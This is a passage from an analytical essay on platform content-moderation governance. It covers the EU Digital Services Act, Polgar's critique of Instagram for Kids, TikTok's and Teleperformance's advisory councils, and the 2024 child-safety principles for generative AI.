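The owner of the investor account said it was a parody. Under the Act, the company must tell the owner which rule or law it relied on, which facts it considered and whether software was involved. The owner then has at least six months to complain to the company for free, and the company can't let software alone decide the complaint. Someone who reported the account can also complain if the company leaves it up. If the complaint fails, either of them can go to an outside dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator, but the body's decision doesn't bind the company. Small companies are generally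 exempt from the rules on complaints and outside disputes.

The Act also partly establishes a springboard duty. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their design creates, including the design of their recommendation systems, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A legislature can therefore write a duty about how content spreads and assign a regulator to enforce it. The Act doesn't require companies to separate their powers or give users a vote.

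The Commission counted almost 50 million reversals in the Act's first two years. If companies moderated throughout that time at the rate of the six months to September 2026, roughly one in 300 decisions were reversed. This suggests that appeals change outcomes and that companies' first decisions are wrong often enough to need them, but it isn't an error rate, because many people never appeal and shopping listings inflate the total.

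American courts haven't settled whether a state can require such explanations. In the NetChoice cases, the Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would burden services so heavily that it would discourage protected speech. The Fifth Circuit thought the companies only had to expand a complaints process they already used. The Supreme Court told both to examine the burden on each kind of service. Given the European figures, the largest companies would have difficulty arguing that they can't explain their decisions, although a smaller service might have a better case.

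### Instagram for Kids

Notice and appeal help once a company has made a decision, but Polgar also wants to know why companies make so many decisions that the public dislikes. In *Social Media Companies Don’t Know What People Want*, Polgar (2022) uses the example of Instagram for Kids. Instagram requires users to be at least 13, but younger children can easily lie about their age, and parents and politicians blamed the company for letting them in. Instagram planned a separate app to draw these children away from the main one. The plan met immediate hostility, and the company paused it.

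Polgar thinks the plan would have worked technically. It failed because parents wanted their children off social media altogether, and Instagram was offering another app from a company they distrusted. He proposes three steps to avoid this kind of mistake.

The first is to understand the whole problem, with help from people in fields such as law, psychology and design. Instagram had treated the problem as children being on the wrong app. With that help, it might have discovered the distrust before it announced anything.

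The company would then have to recognise the trade-offs. Roblox, a gaming service popular with children, was testing a check for its voice chat in which new users took a selfie with a government identity card. Such a check keeps out more children, but everyone who passes it gives up some privacy. Apple hadn't prepared for a similar conflict in 2021, when it announced that it would scan for child sexual abuse material. Campaigners against online abuse welcomed the plan, privacy advocates objected, and Apple later removed mentions of it from its website.

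The last step is to design the product with the people it will affect, including young people, whom social media companies rarely consult. Polgar (2021) had already argued for this in *Improving Social Media Starts Here*, where he compared improving social media to improving road safety. Carmakers added seatbelts and airbags, drivers had to earn a licence, governments passed and enforced laws, and campaigners pushed them all to do more.

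The three steps would probably have stopped Instagram for Kids at an early stage. They are less useful for choosing what to do instead. If parents want identity checks and teenagers refuse to hand over their documents, Polgar's method still leaves the decision to Instagram. He also cites no survey for his account of what parents want, though he criticises the company for this kind of guess. The road safety comparison, which spreads responsibility across society, fits awkwardly with the springboard argument, which puts more of it on the company.

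### Ignorance or incentives

Generalizing from the Instagram case, Polgar says that in his experience, misinformation, hate speech and similar problems persist more because companies don't understand how to act than because they don't care. He thinks most people are wrong to assume that the cause is indifference.

Balkin takes almost the opposite view. He wrote that Facebook will keep misbehaving and apologising, "not because it is incompetent or clumsy", but because its interests conflict with the public's. Facebook sells advertisements, so it needs attention, and false or inflammatory material holds attention well. Moderation costs money, so the company has a reason to delay it.

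The two explanations imply different remedies. Consultation and better research should help if companies lack understanding, but if their incentives are wrong, they will commission the research and then ignore it.

Blackwell's six workshops, held over Zoom in June and July 2022, offer some evidence from inside the companies. The participants, nine of whom had been moderators, came from technology companies, universities and nonprofits and had 230 years of moderation experience between them. They listed obstacles to good moderation and voted on the most important. Working in pairs, they then mapped how moderation works now, redrew the map as if money and technology were unlimited, and discussed what companies could achieve within one, five and ten years.

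Many of them blamed incentives. A former product manager at Facebook and Twitter said that at Facebook, anything that reduced harm also reduced engagement, which everyone in the company was trying to increase. Performance reviews rewarded new features over the slow work of dealing with outsourced moderators. A data scientist at Google said that people notice bad moderation at once, whereas the harm from doing nothing builds up slowly and is hard to measure, so doing less always looks safer.

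Some of what Blackwell heard supports Polgar. Del Harvey, who used to run trust and safety at Twitter, said that nobody had really defined what successful moderation at scale would look like. Another former Twitter employee, who had also worked at Facebook, said that Facebook had spent billions on the problem and might not have improved. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, thought that even unlimited resources wouldn't settle conflicts of values.

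Blackwell has worked at Meta and Twitter, and she first approached people she already knew, because they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. The group was mostly Western, white and highly educated, and didn't include outsourced moderators. Staff who have lost arguments with management may also be inclined to blame management's motives. The group's accounts are good evidence of how these decisions look from the inside, but don't measure how often a company rejected a safety measure because it would have reduced engagement.

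Even so, incentives seem to be a better explanation than ignorance for anything that affects growth. Instagram for Kids is a poor example of ignorance, since a separate app for children would also have brought the company new users. One of Blackwell's participants said Facebook knew from its own data that it was harming teenage girls. A lack of understanding also doesn't easily explain why Meta and X loosened their moderation after years of employing people who understood it well. Polgar's explanation works better for disputes over speech, where a well-meaning company could still have no answer that most people would accept.

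Polgar doesn't hold this view consistently. In 2021 he had already criticised the companies for a business model that exploits users' data and attention. In *Social media companies should be converted into nonprofits*, written while it was unclear whether Musk would buy Twitter, Polgar (2022) argued that advertising obviously conflicts with the public interest. He proposed that a service as important as Twitter should become a nonprofit or a benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes benefiting society as well as making a profit. This would address incentives more directly than his three steps, but he doesn't explain who would pay for it or why the shareholders would agree.

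In the same column he comes closest to naming an enforcer. Companies currently choose their own advisory councils, like the one at TikTok that he had joined in 2020, and he expects government-appointed officials and boards to take over much of that role. Balkin would instead use the law to break up the largest companies, limit what they can do with personal data, and make their immunity depend partly on fair procedures for users, with independent inspectors to audit their moderation.

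Balkin's plan carries less risk, because the inspectors would check a company's procedures from outside. Officials inside the company would be close to individual decisions about speech, and after *Moody* a court might well stop them from influencing those decisions. They would also answer to whichever government appointed them. The present American government has treated content moderation as grounds for refusing a visa, and would presumably choose overseers who shared that view.

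## Advising the companies: TikTok, Teleperformance and the child safety principles for AI

Polgar was sitting on TikTok's US Content Advisory Council, one of the councils he expected government appointees to largely replace. He later joined a similar council at Teleperformance, which supplies content moderators to other companies. In 2024 All Tech Is Human helped organise a set of child safety principles for companies that build AI. All three arrangements depend on companies voluntarily following outside advice.

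### TikTok recruits its advisers

TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in Beijing, was under scrutiny in Washington in late 2019. According to TechNode, the Guardian reported in September that leaked guidelines required TikTok's moderators to censor videos on subjects the Chinese government considered sensitive. TikTok replied that it had retired those guidelines in May. In October Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, asked the acting director of national intelligence to assess the risks the app posed. In November a national security panel began to review ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor.

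TikTok had begun to bring in outsiders before that review started. Fortune (2019) reported in mid-October that TikTok had hired the law firm K&L Gates to overhaul how the company handled child safety, hate speech, misinformation and bullying, with help from two former congressmen, one from each party. The hiring followed criticism of TikTok's Chinese ownership and its approach to young users' privacy. TikTok also said it would form a council of outside experts, and it named the first seven on 18 March 2020.

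Pappas (2020), then TikTok's general manager in the United States, announced the council in *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*. Its chair was Dawn Nunziato, a law professor at George Washington University who specialises in free speech. The other members included Hany Farid of Berkeley, an expert on deepfakes; Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami, who works on discrimination and safety online; and Vicki Harrison of Stanford, a social worker concerned with young people's mental health. Dan Schnur, who taught at two Californian universities, had experience in political communication, and Rob Atkinson came from ITIF, the think tank that later counted Europe's moderation decisions. TikTok described Polgar, also a member, as a leading voice in tech ethics.

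TikTok expected the council to grow to about a dozen members. By mid-2021 it had nine, after the company added Dorothy Espelage, an education professor, and Mutale Nkonde, who runs the nonprofit AI for the People.

In Campus Reform's *Chinese-owned app TikTok taps US professors for 'content advisory council'*, Polgar explained why he joined the council. He said that his career was about building a better future for technology, that healthy public discourse online was a major part of this, and that he looked forward to applying a "multidisciplinary approach". His quoted remarks don't mention China or censorship, the reasons for Congress's interest in TikTok.

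He gave a fuller justification to Information Age, saying that change has to come "both from the outside and the inside". In the same interview he said that self-regulation doesn't work, because the public is uncomfortable with companies having so much power over what people may say. These positions are compatible, because someone who wants legislation can advise a company while waiting for it, as long as the company doesn't cite the advice as a reason not to legislate.

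### What the council could do

The council was to meet TikTok's US leaders every few months, according to GW Law's *Nunziato Named Chair of TikTok Advisory Council* (2020). The first meeting, at the end of March, was about misinformation and election interference, with a presidential election due that November. TikTok asked for "unvarnished views" on what it had done and what else it could do. It did not promise to follow the advice, reply to it or publish it.

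A later council for the Asia-Pacific region had a slightly more formal procedure. Its members would meet quarterly and submit recommendations, which TikTok "will then consider", as LionhearTV (2020) reported, but the company still did not have to adopt them.

The US council's subject was also narrower than Polgar's theory would suggest. TikTok wanted advice on content moderation, whereas his springboard argument holds a company responsible for how far its algorithm spreads a post. With the fake investor's video, the council could have helped TikTok write a clearer rule against impersonation. But the people who run the ranking system would have decided whether to keep financial videos away from strangers until the company had verified the account. It is unclear how often the council spoke to them.

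TikTok has credited the council with one identifiable contribution to its rules. In August 2020, Pappas (2020) announced in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok* a ban on manipulated content that misleads people about events in a harmful way and on coordinated accounts that hide who is behind them to sway opinion. Pappas wrote that the wording "reflects input from members of our Content Advisory Council".

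This fits the agenda of the March meeting, but TikTok said that its guidelines already covered such material. The council seems to have helped clarify the rules without changing much of what they prohibited. Suppose someone edited a video to make a candidate appear to announce the wrong polling day. TikTok could already have removed it for misleading people about an election. Under the new wording, a moderator could cite a rule about manipulated video, and the person who posted it would have had clearer warning. That is a modest improvement. TikTok didn't say which members had contributed, and advice on deepfakes is more likely to have come from Farid than from Polgar.

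Members also got some access that the public didn't have. In July 2022, in *Strengthening our commitment to transparency*, Pappas (2022) promised them confidential material, including the keyword lists TikTok uses to detect posts that may break its rules, which it keeps secret because people could use them to evade detection. TikTok also promised members access to a research API, a tool for collecting public data from the service in bulk. According to TikTok's *Research API* page, some council members tried the tool and commented on its usability and data quality before TikTok extended it to other researchers. The company therefore kept at least that part of the promise, but it is unclear whether members ever saw the keyword lists.

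Nkonde thought the council had been worthwhile. In NBC News' *Months after TikTok apologized to Black creators, many say little has changed*, she said that TikTok had increased its work on equity and brought in more Black advisers since she joined in June 2020. But TikTok had publicly apologised to Black creators and promised to do better at about the time she joined, so it might have made these changes without her. As the headline suggests, many creators hadn't noticed much difference.

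Two campaign groups with no representative among the council's nine members in 2021 got something more specific. In February 2022 TikTok's rules began to name misogyny as prohibited hate, and to ban misgendering transgender people or calling them by a former name. UltraViolet (2022), a women's rights group, said that it and the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD had worked with TikTok behind the scenes for months before the change. This is the campaigners' own account, and council members may have argued privately for the same changes, but it suggests that a company will listen to organised critics even if it has not appointed them.

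### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Polgar was probably still a member in 2024, since his speaker biography from the festival Brain Bar lists four years on the council. Business Insider reported in 2025 that three members with expertise in technology policy, tech ethics and political communication had left. TikTok had chosen Atkinson, Polgar and Schnur for these fields, so Polgar had very likely left by then. The biography of him from All Tech Is Human, which he founded, still lists the seat, so it is probably out of date.

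Of the three people who replaced them, two had conservative or libertarian backgrounds. These appointments can be defended because a council that advises on speech should include people who worry about suppressing it. But a company that appoints its own advisers can also change the advice it gets by replacing them. TikTok had formed the council when it needed to reassure Congress, and it may have changed the members to reassure President Trump. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the app stayed online in 2025 because Trump kept delaying enforcement.

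On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture, owned mainly by American investors, took over TikTok's US service. It also took over trust and safety policy and content moderation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Within days some users accused it of suppressing posts about Jeffrey Epstein and about people federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis, as PBS News Hour's *TikTok users allege censorship after U.S. ownership change* (2026) reported. A content advisory council is meant for disputes like this, but the joint venture doesn't appear to have said whether it kept the one it inherited.

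The written evidence on whether TikTok still has advisory councils is mixed. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the joint venture filed in April, says that the company consults "our regional Advisory Councils" and a youth council. However, the filing covers the last six months under the previous owner, and the sentence may have been copied from an older document. ConductAtlas' *External Advisory Council Engagement* (2026), an automated record of changes to companies' terms, shows that a sentence about advisory councils disappeared from TikTok's community guidelines page in July. That is weak evidence that the councils have ended, since TikTok could have edited the page without dissolving them.

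The new owners have said little about more important matters either. ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the joint venture, which has said it will inspect the code and retrain the system on American users' data. In May Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that after four months the joint venture had given no timetable for this work and had not explained what the retraining would involve. He cited a Justice Department official's statement that a review of the code would take three years. If the council still meets, this would be a good subject for it.

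### Teleperformance and its moderators

Teleperformance is a French outsourcing company that runs customer service and other operations for large firms. In early 2023 it had more than 410,000 employees in 91 countries. Content moderation is a small part of its business, but a reviewer who enforces TikTok's rules may work for Teleperformance rather than TikTok.

Teleperformance set up its council after a dispute about how it treated its moderators. In October 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators in Colombia who checked TikTok videos for Teleperformance earned about $10 a day and suffered trauma from what they saw. The Colombian labour ministry announced an investigation the following month. Teleperformance then said it would stop moderating the most disturbing material, which it calls "highly egregious content". In December it signed an agreement with UNI Global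 Union, an international federation of trade unions, on its workers' right to organise.

The company reversed its decision on disturbing material after four months. In March Teleperformance (2023) said that it had carried out internal audits, and that some of its clients and two outside firms had reviewed its workplaces. It concluded that its moderators were proud of the work and felt adequately supported, but it gave no figures and had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. During those four months it had turned down new contracts for such material but continued to fulfil the old ones, so some moderators presumably never stopped seeing it. The announcement also promised more automated screening, better wellness programmes and an independent advisory board.

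The resulting Trust and Safety Advisory Council first met on 10 July 2023 in Santa Clara, California. According to Teleperformance, the council discussed new regulation, the effect of generative AI on harmful content, and moderators' wellness. The company's list of eleven members includes Polgar, the heads of several child protection and digital rights organisations, and Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA, who is known for her research on moderators' working lives. It also includes the chief executive of ActiveFence, which sells trust and safety technology, and a former policy head at Instagram, but no moderator or union official.

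*Child Online Safety – A Policy Landscape Review*, which Teleperformance developed with the council, recommends policies for protecting children online. This is a worthwhile subject, but the dispute had been about moderators' working conditions. A moderator in Bogotá would presumably want to know how many hours a day anyone should watch violent videos, and who pays for counselling after they leave the job. The agreement with UNI seems more likely to help with that, since a union can bargain over hours and pay.

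For a time, Polgar was apparently in the unusual position of advising both TikTok and a contractor that had moderated for it. Moderators' conditions depend partly on the contractor and partly on how much the client pays and how quickly it wants videos reviewed, so he could have raised the problem with both companies, though it is unclear whether he did.

### The child safety principles

Offenders can use generative AI to produce sexual images of children, including images of a real child made from an ordinary photograph. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, worked with All Tech Is Human and a group of companies on ways to make this harder. In 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the resulting principles. All Tech Is Human also lists Invoke, another AI company, among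 the signatories.

The principles cover a model's development, release and later use. A company that builds an image generator should search its training data for abuse material, remove it and report it. It should also keep pictures of children apart from sexual images of adults, because a model that has learned from both can combine them. Before release, it should test the model and add safeguards against abusive requests. After release, it should keep looking for misuse. Sites that host other people's models should refuse those made to produce abuse material.

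The early steps matter most for models that anyone can download, which several signatories publish. Once a model is on an offender's computer, the company can't block a request or withdraw the model. Advice that reaches engineers before they choose the training data can therefore do more good than a complaint after release. This is the best argument for working with companies from the inside, and it applies better to the AI principles than to anything TikTok's council is known to have done.

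The commitments are voluntary, and signatories face no penalty from Thorn or All Tech Is Human if they fall short. OpenAI, for example, promised to publish a progress update every year. Such updates can show which measures a company has adopted, but they are less useful for judging whether its models have become harder to misuse. Someone outside the company would have to test that, and in the United States a tester who tried to generate child sexual abuse images could be breaking the law.

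All Tech Is Human calls the agreement "a watershed moment", and it did bring together fierce competitors. But hardly anyone defends child sexual abuse material, and the companies already had strong legal reasons to keep it off their services. The same method might achieve much less with vaccine misinformation or political abuse, where the companies and their users disagree about what should be removed. Polgar also shares the credit with colleagues at All Tech Is Human such as Sandra Khalil, who discussed the principles in public with Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff. It is unclear how much of the work he did himself.

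### Can an adviser stay independent?

Critics of advisory councils worry that companies appoint respected people and then carry on as before. Music Business Worldwide's *Meet TikTok’s new ‘Content Advisory Council’* placed the council among TikTok's efforts to win the trust of policymakers, along with a new transparency centre and a recruitment drive in Washington. Some members helped with these efforts before they had given any advice. Nunziato said in the announcement that TikTok had shown it took moderation seriously. Before the council had met, Schnur told TechNode that he was impressed by TikTok's voluntary efforts, which he said were not meant to avoid scrutiny.

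The members could still speak freely, though. When TikTok tightened its ban on the QAnon conspiracy theory in October 2020, Farid told NPR that banning such a theory can give it credibility and attention, according to Counter Extremism Project's *TikTok Tightens Crackdown On QAnon, Will Ban Accounts That Promote Disinformation* (2020). He was describing a difficulty for all social networks, but his comment wasn't simply praise for TikTok.

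Polgar, too, kept criticising the industry while he was on the council. He attacked its dependence on advertising and called for checks and balances inside companies. But his main examples in those columns were Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, not the company he advised. He may have chosen them only because they were older and more prominent in American politics, though the columns would look much the same if he had been avoiding discussion of his own company.

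All Tech Is Human has another reason to be tactful. It invites staff from Meta and Google to speak at its events, tries to place its members in technology companies, and needs companies to sign agreements like the one with Thorn. A public quarrel with a large company would therefore harm it more than it would harm a campaign group like UltraViolet, though none of this shows that it has softened a criticism.

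Companies could make advisers more independent fairly easily. Council members could serve fixed terms, so that nobody could remove them for being inconvenient. The council could publish its recommendations, leaving out material such as keyword lists, and the company could reply in writing within a set time. Evans proposed a similar record for when a company rejects its own staff's advice. TikTok could still have refused, but Polgar could then have pointed to what he had asked for and how the company had replied.
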